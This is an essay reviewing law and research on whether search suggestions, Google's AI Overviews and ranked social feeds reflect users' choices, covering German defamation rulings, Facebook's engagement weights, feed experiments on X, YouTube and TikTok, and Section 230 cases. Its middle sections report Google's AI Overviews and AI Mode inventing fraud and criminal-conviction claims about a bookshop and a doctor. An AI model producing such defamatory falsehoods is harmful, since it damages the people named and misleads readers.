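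Users' behaviour did count in Google's favour when the BGH considered blame. The court held that developing and running the software was a legitimate business not aimed at defaming anyone, and that a damaging combination could arise only when users searched in a certain way. Google could be blamed only for failing to take precautions that were possible and reasonable. Checking every suggestion in advance would make a fast search aid impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, although the court thought filters might be both feasible and necessary for some material, such as child pornography. Google's duty to check therefore generally began when it learned of a violation, and from then on it also had to prevent violations of the same kind.

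The Cologne judges had not considered whether Google breached such a duty, because they saw no harmful statement. The BGH sent the case back to them. In April 2014 they barred Google from suggesting "Scientology" with the founder's name, but refused him compensation.

### Suggesting what works instead of what people type

Block and colleagues doubt the BGH's assumption that the most frequent phrases tend to be the most helpful. People often don't know which wording will get the best results from a particular search engine, so a system that learns to copy them will also copy their poor choices. Most existing systems copy people by predicting either how the user will finish the phrase or which suggestion the user will select. The second method already does more than repeat what people type, because it chooses phrases based on how people will react to the list.

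Their own method, which they developed partly at Amazon, scores a phrase by what happens after the search. It is meant to rank first the phrase that gives the user the best chance of seeing and clicking on something relevant. The log records only the search the user made, so the method has to estimate from that one search how other phrases would have done.

Suppose a shopper types "trail sh", finishes it as "trail shoes", and clicks on the pair in fifth place. The operator can run other phrases through its search engine afterwards and see where the same pair would have appeared. It then estimates the value of another phrase as

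value = (chance of being seen at the new position) ÷ (chance of being seen at the old position)

In their main experiments, Block and colleagues assume that an item's chance of being seen is inversely proportional to its position, so the fifth item is a fifth as likely to be seen as the first. If the shopper's own phrase put the pair fifth and "trail running shoes" would have put it second, "trail running shoes" scores (1/2) ÷ (1/5), or 2.5. A phrase that would have put the pair tenth scores 0.5, and the shopper's own phrase always scores 1.

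The division corrects for clicks missing from the log. If we assume for simplicity that everyone looks at the first result, only one in five shoppers who would like the fifth pair sees it, so its click is logged a fifth of the time. Each click counts 2.5 towards the other phrase, and a fifth of 2.5 is 0.5, the chance that a shopper would have seen the pair in second place. Block and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if people click on every relevant item they see and the operator knows how attention falls with position. The estimate can still vary widely, because one click on an item in hundredth place counts 100 towards any phrase that would have put the item first, so their theory also needs a limit on this ratio.

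The operator trains the system on these estimates. When a new shopper starts typing, nobody knows yet which item they want, so the trained model has to predict each phrase's value from the letters and any other context.

Block and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of Amazon product titles, with a simulated log of 3.8 million clicks. The system's first suggestion had an average value of 1.297, meaning that it made finding a relevant product about 30% more likely than the phrase in the log did. Showing the candidate phrases in random order scored 0.787, and leaving out the correction for position scored 1.200. Another version scored 1.240 after learning from an imagined user who knows which phrases will bring up the right product but not how high it will appear. Choosing the best phrase every time would have scored 2.587, about twice the system's score.

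The simulated shoppers behaved exactly as the estimator assumes, so the 30% result was obtained under favourable conditions. The researchers report that some gain remains when the operator misjudges how attention falls with position. They also ran the method on private data from an online shop.

A suggestion of this kind is no longer a forecast of what the user would have typed. The candidates in the experiment came from the log, so "someone typed this before" could still be true of every one of them. But the system chooses a suggestion for its predicted effect on what the user finds and clicks, so the suggestion fails the selection condition by design. The operator can instead argue that the suggestion is useful, and for a shopper this may be the better defence. Choosing suggestions this way might even have helped R.S., because if no page connected him with fraud, a search for the two together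 would have had little to offer. Nothing in the paper suggests that Google works this way.

### When the search engine answers

An autocomplete suggestion leaves the user to run the search and read the results, but Google's AI Overviews also write an answer. In the Munich case, Google's software suggested a search about a scam and then wrote an answer saying there was one. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm commentary, anyone who typed the name of the online bookshop Verlagshaus24 got the suggestion "Betrugsmasche" (scam), and accepting it produced an overview of the company's alleged scams.

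The overview of January 20, 2026 said the bookshop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, which it said made the company harder to identify, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second version six days later was similar. The claimants, the publishing house that runs the shop and one of its subsidiaries, complained by letter and email on February 2. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text.

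Google told the court that it acted only as a search engine, automatically displaying other people's information in response to a query. It also had some evidence that the overview reflected the web, because customers had complained online about paying for subscriptions they had not received, unjustified payment reminders, and changes in the company's name and web addresses. The judges did not think these complaints supported the accusations. According to PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, they found that the reviews on rating sites concerned poor service and order handling, not people unknowingly signing up for subscriptions.

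On May 28, 2026 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It gave three main grounds for treating the overviews as Google's own statements and holding Google directly liable. The first was that the software had put the results into its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. The second, which the court gave more weight, was that the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the genuinely dubious companies that the overviews named, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

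The third ground was that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. They could not demand a retraction from the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusation. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false statement that took investigation to disprove would stay up, and no one would be answerable for it.

Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges applied a press law rule that protects people against false front-page headlines even when the article inside corrects the error. They added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

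Android Authority's *A court just held Google responsible for AI Overviews errors* reports Google's public reply to the ruling, which was that overviews are designed to reflect the web and that the overwhelming majority are accurate. Both claims may be true, but they don't help Google with these two texts. An overview that invents a connection between companies doesn't do what Google says the product is designed to do. The defence would fit an overview that faithfully summarises a false page. Munich's second ground would not apply there, and a court would have to decide whether putting a falsehood into new words is enough to make Google liable.

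Four days later, a Berlin court heard a case close to that situation. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to overviews that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that Google did not steer the content and only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites said. The Munich court, by contrast, had held that only Google could influence the algorithms. But the legal questions also differed, because the Berlin claim was for trademark infringement, which requires Google to have used the brand names in its own commercial communication. And according to SKW Schwarz, the Berlin overviews stayed close to the search results, with a link behind each statement.

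The Munich judges agreed with the BGH's 2013 judgment that content is the operator's own when the operator's program makes the connection, but they disagreed about when liability begins. The BGH had excused Google from checking suggestions in advance because that would severely impair a fast search aid. The Munich judges saw no such obstacle for overviews, since Google can compare each one with its source pages without contacting whoever wrote them. People also don't need overviews to use the internet, because ordinary links already make it searchable.

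Munich Regional Court I also distinguished overviews from autocomplete suggestions on the ground that an overview gives an answer, not a question. This is less convincing, because the BGH had held that a suggestion states something. The stronger difference is that an overview comes with pages that are supposed to support it, whereas a count of searches is no evidence of whether a man committed fraud.

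It is still unsettled how much Google must do before anyone complains. The Munich judges thought that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, as in 2013, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. They rejected the idea that Google only has to act on obvious violations.

A court in Aachen followed them on September 24, 2026, in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes longer answers. The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and that Google declined to act on his complaint and on a lawyer's letter. Google therefore knew of the complaint in this case too. The judges remarked that Google could have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

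Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, which it said concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews display web content (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The ruling is an interim order, and under German procedure such cases cannot go beyond the regional appeal court, so the BGH may reach the question first through another case, from Hamm. The appeal court there based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed a further appeal to the BGH (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

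## Do feeds show people what they have chosen?

Autocomplete users have no say in whose searches the software counts, but social media users choose whom to follow. Nick Clegg based his defence of Facebook on that choice. He said in 2020 that platforms hold up a mirror to society, and explained his reasoning in *You and the Algorithm* in 2021.

He compares a feed to a dinner that two people make together, where one buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. According to the full essay, which the Australian business site SmartCompany reprinted, Facebook's users buy the ingredients by choosing friends, joining groups and following Pages (the public accounts of organisations, politicians and celebrities). The ranking system then orders what those sources post, using predictions such as how likely the user is to like a post or to think it worth their time. No editor picks one front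 page for everybody, and people with different friends see different feeds.

Clegg also doubts that ranking is the main cause of division, because polarising content circulates on WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and iMessage, which don't use algorithms to rank messages. He says that in the United States, polarisation had grown most among the groups least likely to use social media, and that in some other countries it had fallen while Facebook use rose. He adds that Facebook gains nothing from hatred, because advertisers refuse to appear beside it. Some independent research supports his doubts about ranking. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* finds that online echo chambers are smaller than people commonly assume and smaller than those offline.

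People spread divisive material on the messaging apps even without ranking. Researchers have since tested whether ranking adds to this by comparing what the same people see with and without it. Likening a feed to a dinner also gives the ranking system a larger role than likening it to a mirror, because a cook can make very different meals from the same bag of shopping. Clegg accepted this, writing that Facebook's decision makers "set the parameters of the algorithms themselves", so the dispute is about how much those parameters matter.

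Some critics also doubt that users really choose what their feeds show them. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* objects that Clegg treats users as rational people making informed decisions. Clegg acknowledged that users have little insight into why a post appears, and he announced new controls, including an easier way to switch to a newest-first feed.

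In the Social Media Collective's *Corrupt Personalization* (2014), Christian Sandvig, who studies media and computing, made the more specific charge that Facebook used people's choices for other purposes. Someone who "liked" a friend's complaint about a McDonald's lobster sandwich could later appear in advertisements as a person who likes McDonald's. When Sandvig shared a link to some joke reviews of a pen on Amazon, Facebook kept his post at the top of a friend's feed for 14 days, labelled "Sponsored" in light grey. He suspects that the software wrongly classified it as an advertisement. He defines corrupt personalization as drawing people's attention to interests that are not their own. If that happens often enough, he thinks people may come to mistake those interests for theirs.

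Sandvig's examples fail the input condition, since an advertiser's money affected what people saw and whose name appeared beside it. We learn less from them about ordinary posts that nobody paid to promote. Sandvig also admits that nobody can clearly define an "authentic" interest. Without a definition, a critic can call any choice they dislike inauthentic, so a fair test needs independent evidence of what users want.

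### Thirty points for a comment

Every large feed has to leave out nearly all posts. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's roughly 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred. The system gathers candidate posts, scores each one by its weighted predictions and puts the highest scores on top. Users supply the evidence for the predictions, but the operator alone sets the weights. The best-documented example of an operator changing them is Facebook's in 2018. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions". The weights became public three years later, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of internal documents.

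Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used those documents to describe the point system Facebook used to measure the success of the change. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that the ranking system itself had treated an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes since 2017.

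In the following invented example, a system uses these points as its weights (leaving out the multipliers) to rank three posts for one user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a comment | Score if all count equally | Score with Facebook's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| A local news report | 12% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.145 | 0.37 |
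| An argument about immigration | 5% | 8% | 4% | 0.17 | 1.65 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but Facebook's points put the argument first. Nearly three quarters of the argument's score comes from a 4% chance that the user will comment. The score is the same whether the comment would be delighted or furious.

Facebook had two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company was also worried because people were commenting, liking and resharing less by late 2017, as Metz reported from the documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Clegg later cited a loss of 50 million hours of use per day as evidence that Facebook had put meaning first. The documents confirm that time on the site fell, but they also show that the change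 slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. The company had therefore exchanged one kind of engagement for another it valued more.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new system was spreading divisive posts while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic, which gave it a reason to complain, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even balance of positive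 and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but used what worked.

This weakens Clegg's argument at its strongest point. Suppose a Polish voter followed that party in 2017, when half of its posts were positive. Two years later, the party's posts have changed even though the voter has made no new choice. The influence condition therefore applies to people who write posts as well as people who read them.

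Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimization. He has a point, since even a newest-first feed rewards those who post most often. Facebook's spokesman added that American partisan divisions had grown for decades before the company existed. Neither reply addresses what Facebook did after it learned of the problem. Its data scientists traced part of the problem to a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Early tests found that reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, so Facebook had run the test for the objective condition on its own feed and seen the output change. It reduced the boost for those topics in spring 2020. A team leader who proposed going further recorded Zuckerberg's answer that Facebook wouldn't launch the change if it materially reduced the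 interactions the company was counting.

### What people click and what they say they want

A company could admit all this and still argue that its weights serve users well. It could say that engagement is the best available evidence of what people want, because people may say one thing in a survey and do another. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A considered preference is what the person says they want after thinking about it.

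For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. While a screen hid the feed, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. To compare the two sets, they showed participants all of the tweets in random order and asked questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

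The table gives some of the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
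| Reader wants tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like these (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's engagement ranking overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first feed. Both feeds depended on the same list of followed accounts, so users' choice of whom to follow can't explain the extra anger in the engagement-ranked feed.

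Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as under engagement ranking. People seem to deliberately want some of the hostility. The researchers caution that a platform has millions of tweets to choose from and might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

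A later experiment separates the accounts people choose to follow from the posts X selects for their feeds. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then checked which of those posts X was more likely to put in the person's main feed. They compared rankings of values with a correlation that runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one.

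The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but what X amplified from those same accounts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. So people do choose accounts in line with their values, as Clegg assumes, and the ranking then departs from those values. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was very slightly positive.

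Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, while the posts that Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with theirs, perhaps because they were answering people they disagreed with. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post can therefore lead the system to show a user more posts they disagree with, which can prompt more arguments. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers have not tested it experimentally, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people.

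### Why a click can misstate a want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a general account of the problem. It describes an operator that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Users sometimes choose deliberately, weighing a post against other uses of their time, and sometimes continue to the next post on impulse.

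A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the operator goes wrong. A user opens a feed with five posts worth seeing, each worth 3 points after allowing for the time it takes. Every further post wastes 1 point's worth of time, so on reflection the user would stop after five. But each time the user is about to stop, they have a probability p of viewing another post on impulse, so on average they view p/(1 − p) extra posts.

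| Feed | Posts worth seeing | Chance that impulse wins | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 20% | 5.25 | 14.75 |
| Tempting | 5 | 80% | 9 | 11 |
| Better | 9 | 0% | 9 | 27 |
| Very tempting | 5 | 95% | 24 | −4 |

Starting from the plain feed, the operator can reach nine views by making the feed more tempting or by finding better posts. More temptation makes the user worse off, while better posts nearly double the benefit. The main lesson of the model is that more engagement can go with more happiness or with less, depending on which feature of the content the operator changes. An operator that looked only at views would prefer the very tempting feed to all the others. It might discover the mistake later, since a user who foresaw an evening worth −4 would do better not to open the app. People decide whether to return when they are away from the feed, so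 those decisions may reveal more about their considered preferences than decisions to keep scrolling.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the operator's error is to misread behaviour. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this error has a consistent direction. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about reactions. Lerman calls the resulting gap between what a system optimizes and what people need "functional misalignment", and argues that neither more data nor better predictions would close it, because even a perfect prediction of what people will click is not a prediction of what they need.

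An item's position in a list also affects whether people choose it. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated unknown songs on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. Different songs became hits in identical versions of the site, because early luck moved a song up the list, where more people tried it. Ratings from listeners who couldn't see the ranking were a poor predictor of which songs would become popular. The download counts therefore partly reflected the site's own ranking, not just listeners' taste.

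*Functional Misalignment* makes an argument without new data, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The results from Twitter and X fit the claim that engagement makes people seem to want some things they don't. They fit less well with the idea that people always prefer gentler content on reflection, because users in the 2023 experiment chose to keep the attacks on their opponents. Lerman also traces political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers to the same mechanism, but those claims need evidence about how feeds affect people, not only about what feeds select.

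### When viewers go further than the recommendations

The best evidence for user choice comes from studies of YouTube. As Milli and colleagues note, these studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Those viewers may have sought the channels out, rather than being led step by step towards extremism by YouTube, as critics had earlier claimed.

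*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a viewer would have watched by relying on YouTube's recommendations alone. Programs, or bots, first watched the same videos as a real person, so that each had the same YouTube history. One bot then kept copying the person, while others clicked on recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bots that copied people, and the difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan material. In a second test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, the suggestions beside the video no longer reflected the earlier history, though the homepage took longer to adjust.

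For these viewers, then, the demand for partisan videos came from the viewers themselves, not the recommendations. But a bot has no opinions, so the method can't detect whether recommendations change what people believe or want. The real viewing histories may also reflect years of earlier recommendations. The results are averages from the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019, so they can't rule out that the changed system led a small number of people to more partisan videos, or that an earlier version led many people to them.

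This result is also hard to use as support for the mirror claim, because a system that steers partisans towards moderate videos departs from their choices, even if most of YouTube's critics would welcome the direction.

Studies using bots have given mixed results elsewhere. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes Twitter accounts that started by following a single news source and then behaved at random for five months. The politics of that first source strongly affected what the bots later saw and shared, and the researchers found no sign that Twitter's feed was biased. On TikTok, users choose much less of what they see, because the main feed comes almost entirely from recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 tests with accounts that started on either Republican or Democratic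 videos. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, TikTok showed the two kinds of account different amounts of partisan material. An outside test like this can't distinguish a bias in the recommendation system's weights from a difference in the videos available or in how other users responded to them.

The mirror claim fails on selection for feeds ranked by engagement. Changing the ranking weights alone can reorder a feed, and on Twitter and X the ranking departed measurably from what people said they wanted or valued, at least in politics. The departures are mostly small, and they don't always favour extreme or hostile content. Clegg is right about the stage before ranking, because the accounts people follow reflect them fairly well.

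### Whether feeds change the people who use them

A feed could misrepresent its users' choices for years without changing their opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one for a random part of a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking had been limiting their exposure to both, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. After three months, the researchers detected no difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

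*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on X. Participants spent a week with the ranked feed and a week with the newest-first one. The news they saw changed a great deal, but their attitudes to it and to the platform stayed largely the same.

An experiment that turns a ranked feed off can detect only effects that wear off once it is off, so neither result settles the matter in the companies' favour. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also turned one on. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had used the ranked feed before. Among them, switching to newest-first made no detectable difference to their politics, as on Facebook.

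Roughly 1,200 people had been using the newest-first feed, and those the researchers moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. About 41% held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People did not change which party they supported or how they felt about the other one.

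The researchers identified a likely mechanism. In the feeds they collected, a post in the ranked feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative than one in the newest-first feed, and only 3% more likely to be liberal. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those accounts if they had switched back. By then, their newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

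This makes it harder for a company to point to users' choices as an independent cause, because the list of accounts a person follows is partly a record of what the feed once showed them. This may also explain why turning the ranking off had no effect on Facebook, although nobody has tested that explanation there. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason for the difference on X. People who had chosen to turn off the ranked feed may have been unusual, and could have reacted to it more strongly than others would. Differences in age, education and other recorded traits did not account for the result. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and the study covered one platform in one summer.

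In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered the ranking itself. They recruited 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked each post for eight signs of hostility to political opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

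In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts on X felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. In answers to questions placed in the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and the second about 5 points more, though the emotional effects had gone by the final survey. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, as saying that they removed nothing from people's feeds.

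This establishes that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking does so, because the researchers chose the posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular. Moving the hostile posts also didn't measurably reduce likes, reposts or time spent, so an operator could perhaps make the change without losing much engagement.

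Liu, Hu and colleagues tried something similar with videos in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and recommendations, then randomly varied whether the recommendations were balanced or leaned to one side. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the changes had little effect on policy opinions. A short session can't show what months of viewing would do, and the researchers say there are practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect. They still argue that the burden of proof is now on those who claim recommendations polarise people.

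That seems fair for the claim that a few sessions of slanted recommendations turn moderates into partisans. But the two experiments on X already provide evidence for the milder claim that a feed can shift some opinions and feelings a little. A company can't treat the experiments that found nothing as proof that its feed leaves users unchanged. Nor does a shift of two degrees in a week prove that feeds divided a country. No one yet knows how long the shifts last or whether they add up over years.

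All of these experiments also compare people who live in the same society and read posts by the same writers. If ranking led Polish parties to attack each other more, a voter with a newest-first feed would have read the harsher posts too. Comparing this voter with someone on the ranked feed would miss that part of the effect, however many people took part. To measure it, an operator would have to change the ranking for whole towns or countries at once, writers included, and compare them with places where the ranking stayed the same.

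## Is a company liable for how its feed selects what others posted?

In an American court, a company can usually defend its feed without proving that the feed reflects its users. Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's defamatory letter, but a website generally isn't liable for displaying the same letter as a post.

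This gives companies a strong reason to stress that content comes from users. But Congress did not limit the protection to services that leave posts alone. According to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Congress was reacting to cases in which services that removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones they missed, which gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

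In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applies its three-part test for Section 230 protection to a ranked feed. The defendant must run an online service, the legal claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have provided the information. The argument that a feed merely mirrors its users bears mainly on the third part. A company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing a post counts as one of its providers and loses the protection for that post.

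### What counts as a neutral tool

The leading case on shared authorship concerned Roommates.com, a website that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for a room. The site required subscribers to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and asked whom they would accept as a housemate. It then used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber saw. Housing groups sued, arguing that this broke fair-housing laws.

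In 2008 the Ninth Circuit gave a split answer. Section 230 did not protect the compulsory questions, or the search system that filtered people by their answers, because the site had itself helped to bring about the alleged discrimination. It did protect an open box for additional comments, even when subscribers wrote discriminatory demands there, since the site had not encouraged them. Under this "material contribution" test, a service helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Offering "neutral tools", which people can use for good or bad purposes, isn't enough. An ordinary search engine doesn't become responsible when someone types "white roommate" into it. (Roommates.com won in the end. The same court decided in 2012 that fair-housing laws don't cover the choice of a person to share one's home.)

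A feed that ranks purely for clicks can still be a neutral tool in the narrow legal sense if it adds nothing to what makes a post unlawful, even though it doesn't mirror its users.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends a broad reading of Section 230, wants courts to stop talking about neutrality. When a Texas court described the law as covering a website that "passively permits" publication, Goldman responded in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, "Publishing is never passive!" In his view, the law protects a decision to leave a post up as much as a decision to take it down. If he is right, a company can admit that it chooses what people see and still be protected, as long as someone else wrote it.

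### When the service recommends a post

Courts then had to decide whether a company adds something of its own when it recommends a post the user never asked for. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Facebook, reasoning that publishers have always arranged other people's material for readers, and that doing this with an algorithm doesn't make a company the author.

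Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part. He imagined an acquaintance who phones a writer, says he has read everything the writer has published, and passes on the contact details of another author with similar interests, then calls again the next week with more names. Nobody would describe the caller as the publisher of those authors' books. Katzmann thought Facebook did much the same when it suggested friends and groups, and that such a suggestion carries Facebook's own message that these people should meet.

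The Ninth Circuit sided with the New York majority that year in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. A man had asked for heroin on a social website, which emailed him when another user replied. He bought heroin from that user and died because it contained fentanyl. The court held that the site's recommendations and notifications were tools for helping users communicate, not content in themselves.

In 2023, the Supreme Court decided two cases about platforms' recommendations without ruling on whether Section 230 protects them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that the platforms had aided the group by recommending its material. The justices unanimously rejected this. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any content with any user likely to view it.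 This is close to the claim that a system merely mirrors its users, but the court used it to decide whether the companies had knowingly and substantially helped to commit an attack. In the companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the justices declined to address Section 230 because the lawsuit seemed bound to fail anyway.

*Doe 1*, decided on April 28, 2026, involved much worse facts. Two Rohingya women, members of a persecuted and mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sued Meta over attacks that drove them from their homes. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 ranking system promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them more, and that the resulting likes and comments encouraged users to write more of them. The case ended before trial, so the judges took the allegations as true.

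They illustrated the theory with two posts, a recipe for fish curry and a false rumour about a Rohingya conspiracy. In a hypothetical example, each post starts with 1,000 viewers, of whom 2% react to the recipe and 8% to the rumour. If the system finds ten new viewers for every reaction, regardless of what the post is about, the recipe reaches another 200 people and the rumour another 800. At the same rates, these new viewers produce 4 more reactions to the recipe and 64 to the rumour, so the rumour's lead in reactions grows from 4:1 to 16:1.

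The court counted this indifference to subject matter in Meta's favour. It found that the women had not plausibly alleged that Facebook treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others, so its system of likes was neutral on its face, and that nothing in the design had made the posts unlawful. The judges acknowledged that the process was circular, since engagement makes posts rise and their rise brings more engagement. But under *Dyroff*, matching people with posts is publishing. Quoting an earlier case, the court concluded that it could not hold Meta responsible for "the unfortunate realities of human nature".

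That phrase leaves out Meta's part in causing the harm. In the example, human nature explains why four times as many people react to the rumour, but the operator decided that each reaction should bring ten more viewers. With a newest-first feed, the two posts would have reached audiences of similar size, even though people's instincts were the same. The court could accept all of this and still rule for Meta, because the material contribution test doesn't measure how far an operator spread a post.

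### Users' choices or the company's own speech?

All three judges in *Doe 1* ruled for Meta because earlier decisions bound them, but all three wrote or joined opinions saying those decisions had gone too far. They based that criticism partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a trade group whose members include Meta and Google challenged Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but the majority explained that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

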